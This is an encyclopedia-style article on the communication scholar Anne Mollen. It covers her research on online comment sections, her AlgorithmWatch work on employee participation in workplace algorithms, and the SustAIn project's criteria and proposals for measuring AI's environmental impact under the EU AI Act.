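# Anne Mollen: from communication research to policy work on the sustainability of AI

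## Training and early research on online public debate, 2006 to 2020

Anne Mollen is a German communication scholar at the University of Münster who works on the sustainability of artificial intelligence (AI). This means the environmental, social and economic effects of making and running AI systems, not the use of AI for environmental ends. Her early research was on newspapers, comment sections and the European Union, rather than computer science or the environment, and AI became her main subject after she moved to the civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2021. In both periods she has asked how far the makers of a technology determine what it does, and how much room is left for the people who use it or have to live with it. She gave a first answer, for online comments, in a book she wrote alone, though most of her other publications have co-authors.

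AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that researches algorithms and AI and campaigns for rules on them. AlgorithmWatch's *Our Approach* describes its method as "evidence-based advocacy": staff carry out studies, journalistic investigations and policy analysis, then take the resulting recommendations to politicians and the public. Its three main topics are fundamental rights, public debate and democracy, and the link between corporate power and sustainability. Mollen's doctoral research would fit under the second and most of her later work under the third.

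The first topic largely concerns automated decision-making (ADM) systems. An ADM system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people, such as decisions about a job, a school place, a police check or a welfare payment. It follows either fixed rules that programmers write or rules that it derives from data through machine learning. A program that ranks job applicants is an ADM system even if a human signs every rejection letter, because it prepares the decision.

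Mollen and her colleagues often call such systems "socio-technical", meaning that their design and what people do with them jointly shape them. In a newspaper's comment section, for example, programmers decide whether readers can reply to each other and whether there is a button for reporting abuse, while readers decide whether to argue, joke or trade insults. Predicting what the comment section would be like requires knowing both the code and the readers' habits.

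### Studies and the Bremen project on European debate

Mollen studied communication and political science in Münster from 2006 to 2009 and then took a master's degree in international communications at the University of Leeds, according to the University of Münster's *Portrait* of her. She next worked as a research assistant at the University of Bremen, on a project within "Transformations of the State", a large research centre on how the nation state is changing as markets go global and governments hand powers to bodies such as the EU.

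The project ran from 2003 to 2014 with money from the German Research Foundation, and its subject was whether a European public sphere exists. The problem is easy to state. EU institutions take decisions for people in many countries, but most of those people follow politics through national media, so it is unclear where a common argument about the decisions could happen. Hepp, Elsler, Lingenberg and colleagues (2016), in *The Communicative Construction of Europe*, the project's final book, define a public sphere as a "thickened space of political communication", and they add that communication counts only when it relates to common issues and to decisions about them. Mollen is one of the book's six authors. They studied Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, with four bodies of evidence:

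- Newspaper coverage: a content analysis of quality, tabloid and regional papers over two artificial weeks in each of the years 1982, 1989, 1996, 2003, 2008 and 2013.
- Journalists: 216 interviews in autumn 2008 with editors and correspondents from 23 papers, plus observation in two newsrooms per country.
- Citizens: 182 in-depth interviews in late 2011, together with week-long media diaries and the interviewees' own drawings of whom and what they communicate with.
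- Online debate: 125 comment threads from 28 forums, all from one week in June 2012 when the European Council held a summit on the euro crisis.

Mollen was the main author of the chapter on online debate, though all six authors share responsibility for the whole book. The team first used a web crawler, a program that follows links from site to site, to map how political sites in each country linked to one another. From these maps they picked the central forums, four per country and four with a transnational audience. The forums were on news sites, political blogs and the Facebook pages of news media. The team chose comment threads under items such as the *Guardian*'s live coverage of the crisis on 29 June 2012 and a *Le Monde* Facebook post about Greece's hiring of civil servants. They then classified how commenters dealt with one another.

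Hepp and colleagues found that the crisis gave people a reason to discuss Europe together, with some threads turning into conflict and others into expressions of solidarity. Commenters fought or sided with each other as members of nations mainly in the transnational forums. Conflict also occurred in national forums, among each forum's own users. This fitted the book's wider finding that the euro crisis had not broken up the European public sphere, which remained divided by country and by type of newspaper.

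The forum study covers a summit week, when one would expect people to talk about Europe, so it is weak evidence about ordinary weeks. The sample also has no southern European country, although the crisis hit southern Europe hardest. The researchers anticipate this objection and reply that they wanted the countries that dominate the making of Europe, and that the south appears in their data as a topic. That seems a fair reply for the newspaper analysis but a weaker one for the comment threads, where it matters who is talking. Solidarity with Greece in a German forum differs from solidarity between Greeks and Germans, and only the four transnational forums could easily have shown the latter.

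Ruth Garland, then a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, reviewed the book for the school and called the study thorough and innovative, but thought it showed the authors' own perspective. In her reading, they present journalists who treat Europe as routine news as advancing in the right direction, and give British journalists, who keep their distance, "a bit of a ticking off". She was also surprised that interviewees in different countries related to the crisis in much the same way, since three of the six countries were outside the eurozone, and noted that the authors do not explore this in detail. Her criticism of bias applies more to the newsroom research, for which Swantje Lingenberg was lead author, than to the analysis of comments.

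### From Europe to interfaces

Mollen's interests were meanwhile shifting from public debate about Europe to the technology people used for it. Her early publications, as listed by the University of Münster, move from several joint papers on the European public sphere to a chapter with Johanna Möller on how media technologies became a political issue in the German debate over the US National Security Agency, an article with Minna Saariketo and Jelena Kleut on design, platforms and interfaces from the perspective of audience research, and a chapter with Frederik Dhaenens on how audiences cope with intrusive interfaces.

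Her dissertation, which Bremen accepted in 2018, belongs to this second group. It appeared as a book in August 2019, with a 2020 copyright date. According to the chapter *Meaning within practices*, the dissertation covers online news media, political blogs and their social networking sites, the same three kinds of venue as the Bremen forum study.

In *Online commenting as civic communication*, Mollen (2020) notes that the word "forum" suggests an assembly of equals, but comment sections have become notorious for hate speech and flame wars (exchanges of insults that escalate). Researchers often study comments by measuring them against an ideal of democratic discussion. Mollen's *Conclusion* explains that she wanted to go beyond this and understand how a comment section becomes a place where people act as citizens at all. She therefore described the range of things people do there, including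 those that no model of good debate accounts for.

Mollen's argument in *Digital spaces of civic communication* (2020) starts with the producers of comment sections, who build in their expectations about how people should discuss politics. She calls these built-in expectations "inscriptions". Christian Strippel's figures on German news websites, from a 2018 talk that the media scholar Axel Bruns wrote up on snurb.info, give an idea of what inscriptions can look like in practice. By his count, 37% of sites let commenters rate each other's comments, 40% had a function for reporting inappropriate content, 5% sorted comments by algorithm, and just two sites had an "editor's pick". A rating button makes sense only if the designers expect readers to judge one another, and an editor's pick presupposes that some comments are models for the rest.

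Users can use these features in ways the designers did not intend. A reader can use the reply box to chat with other regulars and ignore the article, or report an opponent whose comment breaks no rule. Mollen calls the interfaces strategic and the users' practices tactical, a distinction that goes back to the French scholar Michel de Certeau. In his terms, people who own a place can use strategies because they control its layout, while people who must make do in a place owned by someone else are left with tactics. Commenters are in the second group because they cannot change the interface. They can still decide how to use it, and if enough of them use it the same way, they set the tone for everyone who arrives later.

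In *The socio-technical dialectics of online commenting*, Mollen calls this relation dialectical, a term she takes from the media scholar Roger Silverstone, who described mediation as a dialectical process with a social and a technological side. Her chapter *Research design and method* therefore pairs two analyses, because she could not look at the interface first and treat the comments as its effect. In the interface analysis, she examined the commenting interfaces as settings that producers had configured in advance. In the interaction analysis, she identified the typical practices of commenters.

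The two were not quite enough, because the same person may use several practices within a single thread, or even a single comment. In *Meaning within interactions*, Mollen therefore introduces "interaction roles" to distinguish the parts people play as they build up a political issue together.

Mollen concludes from this that purely technological solutions are inadequate against undemocratic tendencies in digital media. Her conclusion combines an empirical claim and a normative one, which need separate support. The empirical claim is that users get around what designers build in, so a new interface will not by itself produce a new kind of debate. The normative claim is that citizens' potential to resist technological inscriptions "remains a fundamental democratic right", which she maintains while acknowledging the hate speech. If she is right, an interface that nobody could use against its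 makers' intentions would be bad even if it produced the debate they wanted.

### Can better design improve debate?

Other researchers were more hopeful about design. In *Roles of Structures-in-Use in the Outcomes of Online Political Talk*, Oliveri (2020) complains that theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that fair discussion leads to just decisions, set guidelines for discussion but seldom describe the material structures that would get people to follow them. He compared Reddit with a second forum because he thinks digital design could influence both the quality of a debate and its outcome. The Engaging News Project, an American research group, traces incivility partly to the nature of online spaces and the kind of talk they make possible, which suggests that changing those spaces would help.

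The Danish public service broadcaster, Danmarks Radio, also set out to develop a comment system that would live up to its public service ideals. Løvlie followed the project team through interviews and observation, and *From Playground to Salon* describes the challenges the team ran into. These challenges suggest, at least, that good intentions do not automatically lead to a working design.

Much of this is compatible with Mollen's view. She denies that technology is enough, and nobody in this group needs to claim that it is. The open question is how much a debate improves when the interface changes and the users stay the same. Her study could not answer this. It described interfaces and classified comments, which shows that people deviate from what designers expect, but finding out how many would behave differently under another design requires varying the design and comparing the results.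 A publisher who found that a new layout halved the number of abusive comments could adopt it without disagreeing with anything in her book.

Mollen's position is stronger on two other points. First, editors who want to improve debate by design can redesign only their own newspaper's site. Strippel found that only about half of German news websites offered comment sections while almost all had Facebook pages, and suggested that much of the discussion may have moved there. Second, rude words are a poor guide to what should be removed. The Engaging News Project cites the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi, who distinguishes incivility, behaviour that threatens democracy, from mere rudeness. A technical filter for rude words would miss polite contempt for a minority and catch an angry citizen with a legitimate complaint. Telling them apart requires judging what people are doing with their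 words, which Mollen wanted designers to stop neglecting.

The normative claim that resistance is a right is harder to defend as it stands. The freedom to use an interface against its makers' wishes protects harassers as well as dissenters, and the targets of harassment may stop commenting altogether. Moderators would still need a way to decide which resistance to tolerate.

### Networks, coordination and advice

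Mollen chaired YECREA, the young scholars' network of the European association for communication research, from 2016 to 2018, while finishing her dissertation. She was back in Münster by the time *Digital Spaces of Civic Communication* came out in 2019. The publisher's page lists her as a research assistant in the communication department and scientific coordinator of the research training group "Trust and Communication in a Digitized World", a doctoral programme funded by the German Research Foundation.

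She also began to advise organisations outside the university. She drew up a strategy for a large regional association in Germany to get more people involved in civic engagement in the cultural sector, according to her speaker profile at SFSCON, a free software conference in South Tyrol. She later appeared at the conference as policy and advocacy manager of AlgorithmWatch.

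## AlgorithmWatch and the case for workers' influence on automated systems

At AlgorithmWatch, Mollen argued that employees and their representatives should help decide how software that ranks employees for promotion works, from the first plans until long after the employer has started using it. Employees often cannot see how the software ranks them, and they cannot avoid it without giving up the job. People who dislike how a comment section works have more options, since they can use it in ways its makers did not plan or stop commenting.

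### Her posts, 2021 to 2023

Mollen's SFSCON profile is undated, and other sources list her as a senior policy and advocacy manager. They differ on how long she held the senior post. According to her University of Münster staff page, *Dr. Anne Mollen*, she held it from 2021 to 2022, then continued to advise AlgorithmWatch and lead SustAIn, its project on the sustainability of AI. But AlgorithmWatch's *New study highlights crucial role of trade unions for algorithmic transparency* (2023), a press release dated 23 February, still lists her as senior policy and advocacy manager and as the press contact.

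The author note to a working paper from the same year also gives the senior title, alongside a post in Münster. She was a senior research associate by the time the German translation appeared, with web sources last checked on 14 August 2023. Her title therefore probably changed between February and August 2023. She may have moved to Münster at the end of 2022 and kept the old title for a few months, which would make the university's dates roughly right too.

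### What trade unions were doing about algorithms

The press release announced a study for the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), a federation of national union bodies that represents 200 million workers. Mollen was the study's lead author. The study was about algorithmic management, the use of software for tasks such as hiring, planning shifts, rating performance or choosing whom to dismiss.

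AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic transparency and accountability in the world of work* (2023) is a 29-page mapping study of which issues unions were taking up, who was active and what they had achieved. It includes short descriptions of 26 countries and territories: twelve in Europe, six in the Americas, five in Asia, two in Africa, and Australia. AlgorithmWatch also keeps an online database on the same subject. Its entries from 2015 to 2022 include ethical guidelines, a strike by drivers for the ride-hailing company Grab, a collective agreement at the telecoms company Telenor and a deal between Italian unions and the delivery company Just Eat.

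In the press release, Mollen summarized the study's finding that unions accepted that transparency and accountability could help, but were mostly still writing principles and learning how automation affected work. The study called for practical tools for union negotiators and for unions to share more about what had worked.

The study gives examples from 26 countries, so it cannot show what share of unions had moved beyond principles. It may also overstate how much unions focus on principles, because a union publishes its ethical guidelines but may not publish a clause it has won at one company. According to the foreword, many governments do not properly implement the international convention on the right to organise and bargain collectively. A negotiator's guide is of little use where the employer can refuse to negotiate.

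Many employees also did not know what to ask about. In Holubová's survey of 1,395 people, reported in *Algorithmic Management* (2022), a third were aware of such tools at their workplace, a third believed there were none, and the rest knew nothing about them.

### Five steps at which employees could have a say

Mollen and Hondrich (2023) tried to supply something more practical in *From risk mitigation to employee action along the Machine Learning Pipeline*, published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of the German trade union confederation. Lukas Hondrich, a colleague at AlgorithmWatch, had developed machine learning systems in e-commerce. He and Mollen read unions' submissions to the EU on AI regulation and scanned union activity in eight European countries. They found similar but rather general fears, many proposals for safeguards, and only a few calls for employees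 to take part in design.

Their answer uses the machine learning pipeline, a concept that computer scientists had already used to trace where bias enters a system. The pipeline divides building and running a system into problem definition, data, model training, deployment and retraining. Different people make different decisions at each step, so "the algorithm" can be examined as a series of decisions. Their most frequent example is a system that matches a company's employees with its vacant posts.

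In the first stage, problem definition, the company decides what the system is for and whether software should do the job at all. Before automation, hundreds of people across the company may know something about who gets which post and why, but afterwards only the system and the few people who run it hold this knowledge. Mollen and Hondrich warn that employees who cannot tell how the company values them may find it harder to negotiate fair pay. Representatives could also insist on a fixed purpose, because a system built to predict something may later be used to prescribe decisions. If most of the IT department is male, being male helps to predict who works there, but it is no reason to offer the next IT job to a man. Deleting gender from the data is not enough, since hobbies or the name of a school can reveal it.

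Somebody then has to define "suitable" and choose data that measure it. An employer may be tempted to use the e-mails and chat messages it already has. This would probably favour remote workers, who leave more messages than colleagues who sit opposite each other, and the employees are the ones who know this. According to Mollen and Hondrich, however, representatives may sometimes want the company to collect more data, such as records of gender, ethnicity or age. Collecting these reduces privacy, but without them it is hard to check whether the system discriminates. Representatives may also want data on which jobs people would like to have.

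**Model training.** The system converts descriptions of each employee's skills and each post's requirements into points in a numerical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for the employee whose profile is nearest to the post. Because the system learns word meanings from existing texts, it also picks up their prejudices, such as a link between certain jobs and men. Engineers can counter this by adding a second goal, such as a low correlation between gender and the recommendation.

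Employees could add a goal of their own. In the German version, *Von der Risikobegrenzung zur Beteiligung* (2023), Mollen and Hondrich suggest that the matching could also consider how close a post is to the work a person wants to do. In symbols, the system might look for the lowest value of

d(skills, requirements) + w × d(career goals, content of the post)

where d is a distance and w is the weight of the employee's wishes. Take two invented candidates. Anna's skills are at distance 0.2 from the post and her goals at 0.8, while Ben's figures are 0.3 and 0.1. With w = 0, Anna comes first, by 0.2 to 0.3. With w = 0.5, the totals are 0.6 and 0.35, and Ben comes first. A works council can argue about w without being able to program.

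It is harder to tell whether the matches are good. The company can ask the supervisor, or check who is still in the job a year later, but it has no data on how the people it rejected would have done. Interviewing rejected candidates or appointing a few people at random would help a little, but both cost money.

During deployment, the system sends its scores to managers and the personnel department, who make the decision. They may follow the scores only when it suits them, so Mollen and Hondrich want clear rules on when people may depart from a score, and checks on whether they follow those rules. They also want the company to monitor results by gender, ethnicity and age, and by combinations of these. If one group does badly, engineers can lower its threshold. This makes outcomes more equal but treats individuals differently, and Mollen and Hondrich acknowledge the conflict.

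A model trained on an organisation's old data gets worse as jobs and people change, often within weeks or months. The usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data, but the system's own recommendations have shaped that data. If it sent mostly men to IT, the new data contains even more men in IT, and the next version learns the pattern more strongly. Mollen and Hondrich say that countering this remains an open research topic, and they ask for continuing oversight by employee representatives and a way for individuals to contest decisions.

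### The case for limiting risks first

Most unions and the EU were concentrating on limiting risks, which is a reasonable place to start. The draft AI Act of 2021 classed systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as high-risk. Providers would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy before selling these systems. A law like this protects people in companies where nobody represents the employees or understands how AI systems are trained. It also makes the provider responsible, since the provider built the system and can repair it.

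A further reason, which Mollen and Hondrich do not discuss, is that employees' interests can conflict with those of other people the system affects. Outside applicants compete with employees for some posts, and a works council that helped set the weights would have some reason to favour the employees. General rules against discrimination protect outside applicants better than participation does.

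Mollen and Hondrich accept that limits on risk are essential but consider them a "very basic safety net". They object that the draft AI Act placed far more responsibility on providers than on the employers who use the systems, that it relied on checks before sale, and that a system can meet every requirement without benefiting employees. Their objection to relying on checks before sale is the most convincing, because selective use by managers and feedback from retraining appear only once the system is running. Their call for a "paradigm shift" seems too strong, because employee representatives need documentation to work with, and providers are much more likely to write it if the law requires it. The final AI Act went slightly further than the draft by requiring employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this requirement gives the representatives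 no vote on what the system optimises.

### Whether works councils could do it

The proposal fits Germany better than most countries. German employees can elect a works council, and under the Works Constitution Act an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the Act has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI. *Implementing employee interest along the Machine Learning Pipeline* (Hondrich and Mollen, 2024) cites an AlgorithmWatch publication saying that people analytics (software that analyses data about staff) may be illegal in Germany without either individual consent or a company-wide agreement. A council that can refuse to sign such an agreement has bargaining power.

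A works council has more influence over some of the five steps than others. If the employer buys a finished product, the provider has already chosen the data and trained the model. Mollen and Hondrich reply that representatives can go through the same steps with the product's documentation before the employer buys it. This is useful, but representatives can then only accept or reject the data and training, not shape them. They keep most of their influence over the system's purpose and use. Workers in companies without a works council lack even this influence. Euronews (2025) reported in October the complaint that many workplaces were introducing new algorithms "without informing trade unions" or the workers.

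Lack of expertise is the larger problem. Common sense and knowledge of the workplace are enough for a council to discuss a system's purpose or the weight of career goals, but not to judge how engineers fill gaps in a dataset, a choice that can disadvantage small groups. The 2023 paper says that representatives need outside experts and training for such questions. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes a "massive qualification task" for employee representatives and has a project to develop a free online course for them. Böckler Impuls (2023), the foundation's newsletter, reported that employers and politicians were also partly struggling to keep up.

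Hondrich and Mollen are more candid in the later text, where they call their five steps "an ideal scenario" that may be hard to put into practice because transparency and experience are lacking and the legal framework is inadequate. They present the scenario as a starting point for discussing feasibility, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

### How others used the idea, 2023 to 2026

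In November 2023 Mollen spoke at an EU forum in Brussels on employment and social rights, in a session called "Workplace Algorithms Co-design". The European Commission's *Workplace Algorithms Co-design* (2023) lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in Münster. The other speakers included Maxime Cerutti of the employers' federation BusinessEurope and Isabelle Schömann of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The shorter version of the working paper, with Hondrich as first author, appeared in March 2024 in a book from the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to the ETUC.

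Practical tools of the kind the ITUC study had asked for also began to appear. In September 2025 the ETUC published a manual on how unions can "negotiate the algorithm" (Eurofound, 2025). It focuses on platform work, such as delivery riding, where a platform can punish workers by blocking their access to the app. Two months later, a conference of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies still had a panel on how to develop a toolkit for unions (FEPS, 2025).

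The pipeline was still in use in March 2026, when Stefan Lücking of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung presented it at a workshop in Vienna and credited Mollen and Hondrich. In *Good Practice*, Lücking (2026) reduces each step to one or two questions and treats problem definition as the key step, because it settles what AI is supposed to contribute. His two office examples come from a separate study of digital change by Tobias Kämpf and Thomas Lühr. In one, a company automated its payroll accounting and saved 40% of the work. The works council was involved early, and the company created new job profiles and offered retraining, while some staff moved to other departments. In the other, a company automated the handling of customer e-mails, mainly to cut costs, but let employees contribute through digitalisation teams and a platform where they could build simple software.

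Both cases support the claim that early participation can change how automation affects jobs. They are weaker evidence for participation across the full pipeline. The payroll project used robotic process automation, which usually follows scripted rules and has no model to train. Lücking also does not report that employees in either company helped to choose training data, set a model's goals or decide when to retrain it.

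## SustAIn and the demand that AI's environmental costs be measured

Mollen also led AlgorithmWatch's research on the environmental and social harms of AI. The project, "The Sustainability Index for Artificial Intelligence" (SustAIn), ran from November 2020 to January 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn*. It faced much the same problem as the works councils, because companies seldom published the data that outsiders needed to judge an AI system.

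AlgorithmWatch's two partners in SustAIn were the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) and the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. The German environment ministry funded the project as one of its "AI Lighthouses", according to AlgorithmWatch's *About SustAIn*. Friederike Rohde coordinated IÖW's part, the online magazine RESET reports.

The CDR Initiative's *Impetus for CDR* (2021) announces a talk on SustAIn by Jens Ohlig, who was the project manager in May 2021. Mollen had taken over by summer 2022, when she signed the editorial of AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn Magazine* (2022) as project manager. The team produced a set of criteria, three issues of the magazine and an online self-assessment tool. Nearly all of this was joint work, though Mollen wrote a short study in German on sustainable AI and digital self-determination alone.

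### How the team chose its criteria

AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022), an article by Mollen and three colleagues from the partner institutes, sets three conditions for sustainable AI. AI must respect planetary boundaries (thresholds beyond which environmental damage becomes irreversible), and it must not worsen problematic economic trends or threaten social cohesion. The article lists 13 criteria, of which six are social, four environmental and three economic.

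*Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (2023) explains how Rohde, Wagner and colleagues developed the criteria. They reviewed 112 academic publications from 2019 to 2021 and eight existing assessment schemes, including one from the Canadian government. They grouped the problems they found into criteria and gave each criterion one or more indicators that can be measured or at least checked. The literature offered few indicators for economic effects such as market concentration, so the team devised its own. It then tested a questionnaire at four organisations that develop AI and discussed the indicators at two expert workshops.

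Mollen is the last of the paper's seven authors, and the project magazine's list of publications leaves her off it altogether, so the criteria are better credited to the team than to her. The paper has 19 criteria and 67 indicators:

- Social: 6 criteria with 23 indicators, on matters such as discrimination, data protection and human control.
- Environmental: 4 criteria with 22 indicators, on energy, greenhouse gases, hardware and what the system could save when in use.
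- Economic: 3 criteria with 11 indicators, on competition among AI makers, effects on the markets where customers use AI, and working conditions.
- Governance: 6 criteria with 11 indicators, on how an organisation runs its AI projects, for example whether it has a code of conduct and a way to complain.

The project's website gives lower numbers, 13 criteria and "over 40 indicators". It lists fewer criteria because the team added the governance group after settling the other 13. That doesn't account for the difference in indicators, since 56 remain without the governance group. The lower indicator count was already in use in 2022, so the team probably added or split indicators later and left the old number on the site.

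The criterion on energy consumption has seven indicators. Developers should consider energy use during development, prefer simpler models, reuse existing trained models, measure efficiency, compress models, train them efficiently and reduce the amount of data. These are sensible habits, but none is an amount of electricity in kilowatt-hours. A company could meet all seven and still use far more electricity than a careless competitor by building a much larger model. The carbon footprint, which is a quantity, comes under the next criterion.

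The criterion on working conditions and jobs has only two indicators: whether somebody evaluates the effects on working conditions, and whether people earn fair wages throughout the AI life cycle. In the self-assessment tool, the first covers excessive monitoring, loss of skills and job cuts, and the second covers pay for work such as labelling training data. Mollen and Hondrich wanted employees to help make decisions about AI systems used at work. Under this criterion, the employer evaluates the effects, although a separate criterion in the governance group covers involving the people affected.

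### A self-assessment without a score

Organisations that use the tool answer between 48 and 66 questions. A company whose AI only controls industrial processes, for example, can skip questions about fairness to individuals. The tool then produces a PDF that sorts the results by traffic-light colour and recommends improvements. AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023) notes that the tool was available only in German.

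A November 2021 talk abstract, SFSCON's *Measuring the Sustainability of AI* (2021), promised an index "to serve as a rating system", but the finished tool gives no overall score. In the third issue of the magazine, AlgorithmWatch's *AI and the Challenge of Sustainability* (2023), the team attributes this to the subject's complexity and says it did not want to hand out a "green" label.

A sample report in the same issue supports that decision. It rates 11 of 19 topics as good, five as capable of improvement and three as needing it. The assessed system does well on energy efficiency but badly on direct resource consumption, which concerns whether the organisation records its energy use and covers most of it with renewables. An overall score of 58%, the share of topics rated good, would have hidden this difference. Any overall score would also have required weighting goals that conflict. For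 example, Rohde and colleagues note that moving a company's computing to a large cloud provider may save energy but strengthens a few dominant firms. The final issue of the magazine leaves open how to deal with such conflicts.

Giving up the score had drawbacks, though. Only the organisation itself sees the PDF, so customers cannot use it to compare products, and an organisation can ignore poor results. The team had also agreed not to publish the data from its four trial organisations, and the paper illustrates the tool with fictitious cases, so there is no public evidence that using the tool has changed an AI system.

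The criteria were also the basis for a set of checklists. The magazine's second issue, also titled *AI and the Challenge of Sustainability* (AlgorithmWatch, 2023), arranges the checklists by phase: planning, data, development and implementation. As in Mollen and Hondrich's pipeline, the first question is whether the task needs a complex AI system.

### Log, estimate, correct

A voluntary questionnaire is of limited use if the organisation answering it doesn't have the figures. In AlgorithmWatch's *Just Measure It* (2023), Mollen and Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, deputy head of its policy and advocacy team, argued that companies should have to collect and publish those figures. Their proposal covers a system's whole life, from mining to disposal, but is most specific about electricity.

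During development and training, companies would log the hardware, the number of calculations, the computing time and the energy used. They would also record the data centre's overhead factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) defines this as the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With a factor of 1.2, every 100 kilowatt-hours of computing require another 20 for cooling and other needs. Emissions then follow from a simple multiplication:

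emissions = computing energy × overhead factor × carbon intensity of the electricity

Suppose training a hypothetical system takes 100 MWh of computing, in a data centre with a factor of 1.2, on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh. Training would then emit 100,000 kWh × 1.2 × 0.4 kg/kWh = 48,000 kg, or 48 tonnes of CO2.

The energy consumption of inference, or running the trained model, is harder to estimate before launch because nobody has used the product yet. Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann want providers to estimate it for low, medium and high use, from test runs or preferably from simulations. If each request to the invented system takes 1 Wh of computing, a million requests a day would consume more energy than training after 100 days and cause about 175 tonnes of CO2 in a year. At 100,000 requests a day, inference would take almost three years to exceed training.

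After launch, the provider would calculate average energy consumption over a set period and correct the scenarios if they were far off. This correction matters because the provider would choose the scenarios and might prefer modest ones. Even an honest estimate can go out of date. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, report that "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, used on average 30 times more energy than models without this ability. If a provider switched its users to such a model, its old scenarios would no longer be useful.

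There were good reasons to include inference. The magazine's second issue cited Facebook researchers who counted trillions of inference operations a day in the company's data centres, and compared leaving out inference to ignoring the petrol a car burns. It also cited executives at the chip maker Nvidia and at Amazon's cloud business, who in 2019 had put inference at about 90% of the cost of machine learning. That figure is weaker evidence because it measures money and comes from companies that sell the equipment. Ebert and colleagues cite a newer estimate that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. Companies that report a single training run may therefore leave out a great deal of experimentation as well as use.

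### What BLOOM emitted

Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann use BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as an example. The electricity used to train it caused about 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into CO2). Counting hardware production and the energy for operating the hardware doubles this figure, they write, and inference adds further emissions.

Anyone can check the first number by multiplying the 433 MWh used to train BLOOM by 57 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh. This gives 24.7 tonnes, or about 30 after applying BLOOM's overhead factor of 1.2.

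The doubling is a cautious figure. In *BLOOM* (2022), the model's developers give a total of about 81 tonnes, more than three times the 25 tonnes from training energy. Manufacturing the equipment adds 11 tonnes, and equipment that was switched on but idle adds 45. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts the published range at 50 to 80 tonnes, so Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann's total is at the lower end. A higher total would strengthen their argument that training electricity alone gives an incomplete picture.

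The 2025 study's results are also a good argument for logging. Its method, which fills in missing data with assumptions, produced a figure of 220 tonnes for BLOOM because the assumed training location and electricity mix were different from the actual ones. Its result for OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to the reference figure of about 15,000 tonnes, but that figure was also an estimate.

A company that published only its emissions could also appear to use little energy because its data centre was in a country with low-carbon electricity, so Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann were right to ask for energy data as well. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model of about the same size, took roughly three times as much electricity as training BLOOM but caused some 18 times the emissions (552 tonnes against 30), mostly because its electricity came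 from a more carbon-intensive grid.

Their table covers development as well as training, and later measurements support including both. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that developing a series of models had about half the environmental impact of training them, based on the makers' records of their own experiments.

### The amendments of April 2023

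AlgorithmWatch had already tried to put such duties into EU law. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act left environmental commitments to voluntary codes of conduct. In April 2023 AlgorithmWatch proposed changes to the draft in *Ensure minimum transparency on the ecological sustainability parameters for all AI systems*, which it wrote with support from the digital rights group Access Now. The paper names no author, so it shows AlgorithmWatch's position but not what part Mollen had in it.

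The central proposal, a new Article 52(4), would require providers of any AI system, whatever its risk level, to document the resources used for its design, data management, training and infrastructure, and what they had done to reduce that use. Other amendments would require organisations to assess the foreseeable environmental impact of high-risk systems before using them. Entries in the EU's database of high-risk and certain other systems would include environmental information, and the Commission would consider environmental harm when deciding whether to add a type of system to the high-risk list.

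The draft article is weaker than the demand it was meant to carry out. AlgorithmWatch's explanation calls for "public-facing" transparency, but under Article 52(4) providers would make the information available "upon request", and the article does not specify who may request it. Its list of what to document also omits the use of AI systems, though a month earlier SustAIn's magazine had called it negligent to disregard inference. The words "including but not limited to" would have allowed inference to be included, but a reluctant company could have read the list narrowly.

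The case for going beyond high-risk systems is strong, because the AI Act sorts systems mainly by the danger they pose to people's safety and rights, which has little to do with how much electricity they use. A program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk yet run on one ordinary computer, while a popular image generator may need thousands of chips.

However, covering every system would have included those of small firms, and critics said that measuring was too complicated for them and would hinder innovation. Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann replied that easy methods already existed. AlgorithmWatch's *Sustainable AI* gives two examples. Code Carbon runs alongside other software and estimates its emissions, while a website by the AI company Hugging Face makes a rougher estimate from the hardware and training hours. Their reply is a good one for firms that train their own models.

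It works less well for a firm that rents a model over the internet, because the firm can't see the servers and depends on the provider's figures. In *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, Alder, Ebert and colleagues (2024) recommend measuring whole servers, since sensors on the main chips miss much of the energy use. They acknowledge that many data centres don't yet do this and that smaller companies could be at a disadvantage. They would therefore accept estimates where measurements are missing. They also suggest a minimum amount of computing below which companies that adapt an existing model need not report. AlgorithmWatch's amendments had no such threshold, and including one would have met most of the objection without exempting the largest consumers.

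### What the law requires

The European Parliament adopted part of the demand, proposing that companies measure the energy and resource use of high-risk systems and foundation models, the large models on which others build products. Researchers and other organisations had also called for mandatory environmental data, so AlgorithmWatch's influence is hard to isolate. The final Act, in force since August 2024, requires less than Parliament proposed. In the table, "general-purpose models" is the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

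| Demand in 2023 | AI Act as adopted | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource data for every AI system | Energy data for general-purpose models, computing data for high-risk systems, voluntary codes for the rest | First duty in force since August 2025, second postponed to December 2027 |
| Estimates for inference | No explicit duty | Voluntary code of practice asks for the computing used in inference |
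| Public access | Authorities only | Still authorities only, according to Ebert and colleagues |
| Standard methods of measurement | Commission to request technical standards | Standards still outstanding |

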